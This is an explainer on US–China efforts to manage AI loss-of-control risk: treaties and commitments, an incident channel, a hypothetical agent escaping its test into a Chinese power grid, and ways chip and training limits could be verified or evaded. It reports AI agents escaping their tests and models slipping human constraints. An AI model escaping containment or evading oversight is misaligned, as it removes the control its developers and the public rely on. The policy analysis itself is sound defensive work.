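The ozone treaty is a more limited guide to AI. Substitutes replaced CFCs in most uses, and weaker or more specialised AI might similarly provide most of the medicines and software that people hope to get from superintelligence, but it would not satisfy a government that wants military supremacy. Trade penalties are also harder to apply. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten, although it could offer to relax the restrictions in return for restraint. Countries also can't detect dangerous AI training by sampling the air,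 as they can with CFC emissions.

Nuclear history can make agreement on AI look easier than it is. By 1946, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that an AI accident is harder to imagine, and that governments may have to act before anything comparable happens. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned the early nuclear industry. A country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so it can accept a cap. No one has identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

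Other differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did and have less incompatible economic systems. AI research is also much more public than the atomic programmes were, which makes a surprise like the Soviet test of 1949 less likely.

Perhaps the most important difference is what each side wants to keep. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons because it thought it could use them. No government can use an AI that has escaped its control, so a promise to prevent escapes, or to warn others of one, would require governments to give up about as little as the hotline did. But a promise not to build superintelligence would require a government to give up something it hopes to control, as the Baruch Plan would have, and a shared fear of losing control would have to outweigh that hope.

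Such a promise would also have to last until researchers learned to control superintelligence. The ABM and INF treaties each held for about thirty years and New START for fifteen. When they ended, the parties could build more of a weapon they already knew how to control. If a moratorium on superintelligence ended too early, the parties would face the same danger as before, and they would probably have better chips.

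## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed about losing control?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. By December 2026 they had endorsed one multinational declaration, announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and reached two understandings about human control of weapons.

Everything Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other about controlling AI is either a statement or a political commitment, not a treaty. A statement describes a danger without promising anything. A political commitment is a promise that is not legally binding. A treaty is legally binding, and a government that breaks one usually has to justify itself to its allies and its own legislature.

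### A declaration and an awkward meeting

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories recognised that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and named problems of control among the possible causes. They promised to study the risks together but left each country to make its own policy.

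Two weeks later Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, and the leaders authorised talks. Officials met in Switzerland in May 2024. Four people who were there said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally suspects a trap whenever Washington proposes to restrict a capability. Much of this account seems to come from the American side, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

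In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control includes software that detects incoming missiles or ranks possible responses, and AI could run that software while a person still made the final decision. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping to the statement. Sullivan valued the understanding mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

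### From Mythos to the September talks

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

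On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. His remarks concerned development and governance in general, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific that month. He described a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Such a protocol would address misuse, which was also largely why Mythos had alarmed both governments. Misuse is a different problem from loss of control, because a model that follows a hacker's instructions is still under human control.

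By mid-September the dialogue had still not taken place. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at Mehta's think tank, thought a session before Xi's visit to Washington looked "entirely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. The dialogue took place a few days later, at trade talks in New York. The Chinese business magazine Caixin reports that Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice-Premier He Lifeng there on 20 September. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

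Placing the AI dialogue inside the trade talks helps because the officials who lead it meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it also ties the dialogue to the chip dispute that derailed the Swiss meeting. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may have no forum.

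### One summit, two texts

Xi's visit ended on 25 September, and each government published an account of it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
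| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. But the two governments have not agreed on what to call their subject. The White House announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording, which falls short of adopting it. The difference could matter in an emergency if an official in Beijing had to work out what an American warning about "super intelligence" meant.

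Neither passage mentions loss of control or defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or how each side would notify the other. When Xi met Trump on 24 September, he proposed that they guard together against the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, which again left out AI that nobody directs.

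The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump then ruled out a slowdown before the agreed talks on AI's risks had properly begun, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and said he did not want to open the technology up to China.

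Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This addresses loss of control more directly than anything in the September texts, though he was announcing an exchange of advice that no country has to follow.

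### Three wordings of one promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, and he described the agreement in three ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he spoke of not launching a major military operation without a human being involved.

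These would be three different rules. The first would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps a supply computer's choice of route. The second would exclude minor decisions. The third could let one general approve an operation in the morning and AI choose every target until nightfall. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the announcement, also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

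VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no mention of limits on military systems in the Chinese account. Xi's statement is broader than Bessent's and commits him to less. It is still the plainest statement either president has made to the other about control, and it goes further than Xi's September remark about misuse.

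By late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both armed forces have reasons to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the armed forces have not passed, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

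The understanding also mostly addresses a different danger. It would keep people in charge of decisions to attack, but the agents that targeted outside systems in July 2026 were being tested, and nobody had decided to attack.

### The session due in November

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue. Their teams were still settling the agenda and participants. It remains unclear whether the session took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be the natural occasion to announce any result.

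The topics China wanted to discuss are better documented. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). First, the two sides would agree on how to classify AI risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. Second, they would decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that did not report. Third, China wanted to participate fully in discussions of AI governance and wanted more countries to be heard. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time for such details in September.

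The second topic is surprising because a requirement to report by a deadline, with consequences for failing to do so, would be much closer to a binding duty than anything the governments have announced. The commentary is not a negotiating position, but an account with these connections would be unlikely to publish an idea that Beijing found absurd.

American expectations were lower. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

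### What an incident channel needs

A secure line between two capitals is easy to set up, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963. But Kennedy and Khrushchev knew where their own missiles were, while neither Trump nor Xi can know what every AI company's agents are doing. A channel for AI incidents therefore depends on extensive supporting arrangements. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, listed many of them for VOA.

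Companies must first be required to report incidents to their own government. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's article. Under both laws the reports go to state agencies, but the channel connects national governments, so state officials would have to pass them on. China's rules also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. A company that expects punishment or bad publicity may still decide that an incident was not serious enough to report.

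The governments then need a threshold for a warning. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Chan's test would produce fewer alarms, but it would miss a system that had copied itself across a hundred foreign servers without yet damaging anything, when an early warning would be most useful. Triolo's would cover that system, and perhaps also hundreds of trivial intrusions. Neither would cover an AI that had taken over part of its developer's own network and gone no further.

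A better threshold might combine these two tests with a third, whether the developer can still stop the system. A contained intrusion that did no harm could go into a monthly summary, while an uncontained one would justify an immediate call, however small the damage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that any incident involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

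The channel would also need people to answer it, and Triolo expects them to be technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. They would have to tell a real loss of control from an ordinary hack or a misunderstood log, possibly in the middle of the night, and have the authority to send a warning before every ministry has approved the wording. Public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

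Finally, the channel has to protect secrets, and Triolo thinks its survival will depend on this. If Washington warns Beijing that an agent broke into a bank through an unknown flaw, Beijing learns that the flaw exists and that an American model can find such flaws. The reply can be just as revealing, because a government that confirms which of its systems the agent reached also reveals which ones are weak. The governments could agree on a short standard message that covers the time, the affected systems and whether the agent is still running, but not how the model works. They could also promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions. Otherwise each would probably report only what the other had already discovered.

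### An agent in a power company

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on difficult security tasks. On day 0 the agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a power company in southern China, looking for a solution. On day 2 the power company's engineers notice and trace the traffic to a rented server in Virginia. To them it looks like an American intelligence service preparing to cut off the electricity.

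The American company finds the intrusion in its records on day 5. If it has 72 hours to report, Washington may not hear until day 8, and officials take another day to check the facts. Their warning arrives on day 9, a week after the Chinese government began to consider how to respond. A faster line between the capitals would save almost none of that time. Better monitoring inside the company could save five days, and a rule requiring a first report within a few hours could save nearly three more.

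The victim may well notice first, so the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. On day 2 Beijing could ask whether an American agent had escaped human control. Washington could then ask its companies to search their records for the power company's addresses, which would be much quicker than waiting for one of them to find the problem by chance.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either capital would assure the other that an intrusion by a runaway AI agent was not a deliberate attack. A government caught spying would also have reason to blame a runaway agent, which could make the explanation hard to believe even when it is true.

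Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking there is an 80% chance that the intrusion was deliberate and a 20% chance that it was an accident. They assume Washington would always report a real accident, but would also falsely claim one in half of the cases in which China had caught it spying. After the message, the chance that it really was an accident is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

The message helps, but the officials should still think an attack is twice as likely as an accident. If they believed Washington would lie in only one case in twenty, they should put the chance of an accident at 83%. The channel is therefore of little use unless its messages are hard to fake.

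The American officials could make their message harder to fake by listing every system the agent had entered, including those the Chinese engineers had not found. An intelligence service would seldom want to do that, because it would lose its access. The officials could also hand over the agent's records, with the sensitive parts removed. A warning is much more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a spy who has not been caught has little reason to confess.

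The reverse case is harder because many Chinese models are free to download. If someone in a third country ran one and it broke into an American hospital, the Chinese developer would have no records of the run and Beijing would have nothing to report. Bessent already calls Chinese models "dangerous" and blames them for AI-based attacks, so an honest "we don't know" from Beijing might sound evasive.

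The channel could prevent a war over an accident, which would justify building it. It would do much less about the accident itself, because it would not require Washington to stop the test, help remove the agent from the Chinese network or keep the company from repeating the experiment the following week.

### How afraid are the two governments?

In the week before Xi's visit to Washington, China's minister of state security, who runs its main civilian intelligence service, published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Official statements are imperfect evidence of what governments believe, but this article is better evidence than a diplomat's speech about the future of mankind because it appeals to the party's own interest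 in staying in power.

In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, said there were signs that the most advanced models were already escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion would put human survival at risk. Chan notes that Xi named technological loss of control as a risk in a high-profile speech in July, and that official documents now mention the subject more often. This is a considerable change since the Swiss meeting of 2024.

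Beijing may be willing to discuss an agreement because it is frightened of AI, or because it is losing the race. Chan observes that China seems readier to discuss one as it appears to fall behind, and a government in that position has a motive to play up the danger. The Los Angeles Times describes a similar pattern in earlier negotiations over trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing said it was behind and won concessions that Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage.

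If China only wanted to slow its rival, it should welcome talk of a slowdown. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard gains the most from a halt that actually stops both sides. Beijing instead accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Perhaps it expects to catch up, as McGuire thinks, or assumes that any limit proposed by Americans would leave America ahead for good. It had reason to assume this, because it was responding to a proposal in which Amodei called both for a slower pace and for democracies to keep their lead.

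Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, accepts that the party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees a problem that needs an international solution. Beijing could try to solve the problem at home by watching its own companies more closely. The public record doesn't show whether he is right, because a government that preferred a domestic solution could have agreed to everything China has agreed to so far. Such a government would be less willing to accept Yuyuan Tantian's idea of consequences for failing to report, so if Chinese negotiators press for that, it would be some evidence that Beijing does want an international solution.

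The Trump administration is divided. Parts of it were alarmed by the newest models and over the summer came to support a loose federal framework for releasing them. Other senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China. In September, Trump called the concern about AI's dangers a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a strong and smart president.

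His tone was milder in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd reports that he also spoke of "joint guardrails" while repeating that whoever wins the race wins. These remarks are compatible if the rules he has in mind cost very little. They don't suggest that he thinks losing control is likely enough to justify giving up part of a lead.

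Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, the two governments are talking for opposite reasons, the United States because it is ahead and China because it is behind. American willingness to talk could then fade as China catches up, which is when an uncontrolled race would be most dangerous. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

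### Rules that resemble each other

Governments have also been writing domestic AI rules, some of which are starting to look alike. GCSP's article, an opinion piece first published by Forbes, identifies four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot reliably control. It calls the fourth the most debated and the hardest to define. Governments therefore agree least about the danger that a treaty on loss of control would address.

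Governments agree more about which models to watch. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ operations, the total arithmetic used to train a model. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need more than three years to do that much. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress uses a similar figure. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models from about a tenth of that amount.

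Several governments also want developers to test such models for dangerous abilities before release. A US executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to models before releasing them, but explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have published a framework that requires tests for extreme risks.

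This convergence could help a future agreement, because two countries that already count training operations and collect incident reports would have less to invent. But either government can still repeal its rules without breaking a promise to anyone, because similar rules do not create a shared obligation. The rules also differ in force. A European duty carries fines, an American invitation carries none, and a laboratory's framework is self-imposed. Testing before release also comes too late to prevent escapes like those of July 2026, which happened during the tests.

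Wider international efforts have the same gap. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it and China has not signed. The convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on unreleased systems. A state would be most likely to build superintelligence through these kinds of work.

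The United Nations General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025, neither of which can impose restrictions. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. The panel might eventually help two governments that disagree about the danger, since neither could easily dismiss it as speaking for the other. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

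### What would break these promises?

A promise restrains a government only if some action would clearly violate it. The American and Chinese commitments vary a good deal by that standard.

| Commitment | What would clearly break it |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Almost nothing |
| Understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use one, though the other side could not see this in advance |
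| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Refusing to meet |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Refusing to set it up, though it has no deadline; silence about an incident might not count, because nobody has defined one |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | A major attack that no person approved; a hurried approval would probably comply |

None of these commitments limits how capable an AI system may become or how much computing power a company may use to train it. A company in either country could build a model ten times larger than any before it, have it design its successor without anyone checking the results, and give it unrestricted access to a data centre. The company's government could allow this without breaking any promise to the other government, and it is not clear that it would have to tell the other government.

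The American restriction on selling advanced chips to China is probably the firmest limit on either country's AI, and Beijing never accepted it. The US Commerce Department tightened the restriction on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

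## Could limits on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to limit advanced AI, they would have to limit something that each could verify independently. The main candidates are chips, training runs, the release of untested models, and research.

### What could a treaty limit?

Chips are the easiest of these to count, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. A data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, is too big and uses too much electricity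 to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with the power of 10,000. The researchers aren't sure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

A limit on training is harder to check, because a chip doing forbidden training looks much like a chip answering customers' questions. Treaties would probably express the limit as a total number of operations. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but more than three years to perform 10²⁶. A smaller hidden cluster can break the treaty if the limit is lower.

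If a treaty banned the release of untested models, everyone could see a release, but they couldn't tell whether the released model was the one the developer had tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and they say the tests are still immature. The ban would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

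Research is the hardest to observe, since developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could keep track of where they work and interview them.

### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that owners are telling the truth about what their chips do, and confirming that nobody has chips the inspectors don't know about.

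For the second task, each government would give the other a register of its chips and let inspectors visit the sites. Inspectors could check the register against manufacturers' sales records. If the records show that a country bought 500,000 chips and its register lists 490,000, inspectors can ask about the other 10,000. Smuggling weakens this check, because the records may not trace chips past a middleman. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. For newer chips, servers in known places might also verify location by sending signals and timing the replies, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. But if the owner extracted a chip's secret key, a computer somewhere else could reply in its place.

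For the first task, inspectors could use compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm how the owner used 290,000 of them, the other 10,000 could have supplied about 8.5 × 10²³ operations, not quite enough for a training run of 10²⁴. However, the owner could save a half-trained model and resume training the following month, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-days over the whole life of the agreement.

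Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, three technical and three that depend on people.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A chip running work its owner has not declared | Flaws planted by an untrusted supplier | Technical problems unsolved; owners may have to replace older chips |
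| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Chips with no tap attached | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but nobody has proved them against a hostile state |
| Power meters and other sensors, with inspectors re-running samples of the work | More computing than the owner declared, or work that inspectors can't reproduce | Code and data designed to pass the re-run | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
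| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows and will report | A project run by a few loyal people | Almost ready |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | People who lie well | Almost ready |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, suspicious purchases, intercepted orders | Small sites; an agency may also be unable to show others its evidence | Governments already do it |

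The effectiveness of the methods that are ready now is the hardest to estimate. A whistleblower programme might expose a secret project in its first week or never, and a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret national programme would take an enormous personal risk. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers could eventually give states real confidence, but that a government could probably get around them until engineers make much more progress.

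Work on verification has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring devices and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it has a reason to be optimistic, and its pilot is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US to use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

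Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the technical methods they studied are years away, but they think physical inspection could often substitute for them in the meantime. For example, training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than using it to answer questions does. Inspectors could therefore prevent large-scale training by dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allowing only slow connections between groups. This would be less threatening than most inspections because inspectors would not have to read any of the owner's code. But a new training method that needed less communication between chips would defeat it.

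### A ban with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could build it safely. The numbers in the draft are the team's best guesses.

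| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an older model | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the reference level in South Korea's law, and below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low to leave a wide margin below any level that might be dangerous.

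Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and either move it into a declared facility or convert its existing site into one. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so hobbyists and small firms could mostly ignore the treaty.

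The draft would also ban or control research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Each country would need a domestic agency to punish violations, and foreign officials could interview AI researchers. The proposal also suggests paying such researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

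They don't expect anyone to sign this treaty soon, so they describe steps toward it. The two presidents would first make a joint declaration, which might include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The second step would add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most important AI systems, and notice of large training runs. The two countries would then test inspections and negotiate the limits before the full treaty took effect. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second step, though the two governments have skipped most of the first.

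A government that suspected another of cheating would first question it, and the other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The treaty's council could then order an inspection, and inspectors would have to get into the site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes.

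This procedure has a serious flaw. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would order inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. The accused government would also have to approve the inspectors. But a member would not need the council's permission to attack, so a government whose request for an inspection had failed would have to choose between doing little and using force. Bernard Baruch tried to remove the veto over punishment in 1946, and removing the veto over inspections would be at least as useful. Baker and colleagues mention another remedy, borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation, which is to presume that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate.

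The draft is also becoming outdated. It concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was not clear that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do a large part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive inspection. Coding agents already play a large part in AI engineering, so a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls.

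### Asking for less

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a much smaller measure, in which governments would agree on technical benchmarks to mark the start of an intelligence explosion and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had reached them. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for one month and call an international convention to decide how to govern what came next.

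Only the United States would promise to pause, so nobody would need to inspect China. A country with a lead of more than a month could also pause that long and still be ahead. But the delegates would have a month to settle questions that took nuclear negotiators decades, and they would be starting when winning looked closest. The proposal contains no limit that would still apply if the convention failed, so it seems most useful for making governments prepare in advance.

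The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a more detailed alternative in July 2026. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence until about 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to sites that both countries could inspect. Companies could keep training better models there, up to a ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and spend years using it to work out how to control anything more powerful.

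Plan A would require governments to give up much less than the draft treaty would, since their companies would keep improving and selling AI, but to reveal more, because developers would have to publish how they train their models. The two plans also treat cheating differently. Plan A's designers expect to trace about 98.5% of existing chips. If a country owned the equivalent of 3 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 45,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. That would defeat the draft treaty, which is why Scher and colleagues insist that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total.

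Under Plan A, a secret project of that size would compete with legal projects that had far more chips. The plan's designers calculate that the secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. This approach is clever because cheating would gain little even if inspectors missed some chips. Its weakness is that the secret project could draw on everything the legal projects published while keeping its own advances secret. The calculation also depends on how fast a small group could improve its algorithms, which is one of the hardest things to predict in AI.

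Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo says that even if they do, there is roughly a 15% chance that the plan ends in total catastrophe.

### Does a stag hunt need punishment?

Even if the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, inspectors may have to do more than reassure each side that the other is holding back. A government acts on its own beliefs, and it may be tempted to cheat if it thinks it would win the race. Scher and colleagues come close to treating reassurance as enough when they call the incentive to cheat illusory, on the grounds that everyone loses such a race.

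The two equally capable governments in the earlier example consider catastrophe nine times as bad as a safe victory is good. If both put the risk of losing control at 20%, neither wants to cheat. Suppose their scientists then make progress and the governments come to believe the risk is only 5%.

| Outcome for each government | Risk of 20% | Risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | −1.00 | 0.50 |
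| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| It holds back alone | −2.60 | −1.40 |

If a state's scientists put the risk at 5%, the state does better by building alone than by holding back along with its rival, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. The state is just as tempted to build if the scientists are wrong to think the project is safe.

This is a problem for a moratorium meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. As they make progress, the danger that deterred the parties from cheating shrinks, so cheating becomes more attractive before the work is finished. The treaty may therefore need penalties later, even if reassurance was enough at the start.

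The size of the penalty depends on how likely inspectors are to catch a cheat in time. Let G be what a government expects to gain from cheating without discovery, F what it loses if others discover and stop its project, and q the chance that they do. Cheating is then worth (1 − q)G − qF, so it does not pay if

q > G / (G + F)

Here G is 0.50. If discovery only stops the project, F is 0 and cheating is always worth trying. If discovery leads to an open race, F is 0.45 and inspectors have to catch at least 53% of cheats to deter cheating. If a penalty raises F to 2, they need to catch only 20%.

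Several inspection methods together can be likely to expose a secret project even if none is very reliable alone. If each of the three methods that depend on people had a 30% chance of exposing the project, and they worked independently, together they would have a 66% chance. On the same assumptions, all six methods would have an 88% chance. Real methods are less independent, because a government that confined its project to a few loyal people would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

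In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues recognise the need for punishment. They write in their notes on protective actions that deterrence has to work even on governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built superintelligence.

### Chips, trade and a share of the benefits

The mildest penalty for a country that breaks the treaty is to stop selling it AI chips and the machines that make them. Under the draft treaty, members would sell these only to one another, which would give most countries a strong reason to join because they have no other source. The council could also limit how many chips are made worldwide each year, so that no member could stockpile enough to quickly build advanced AI.

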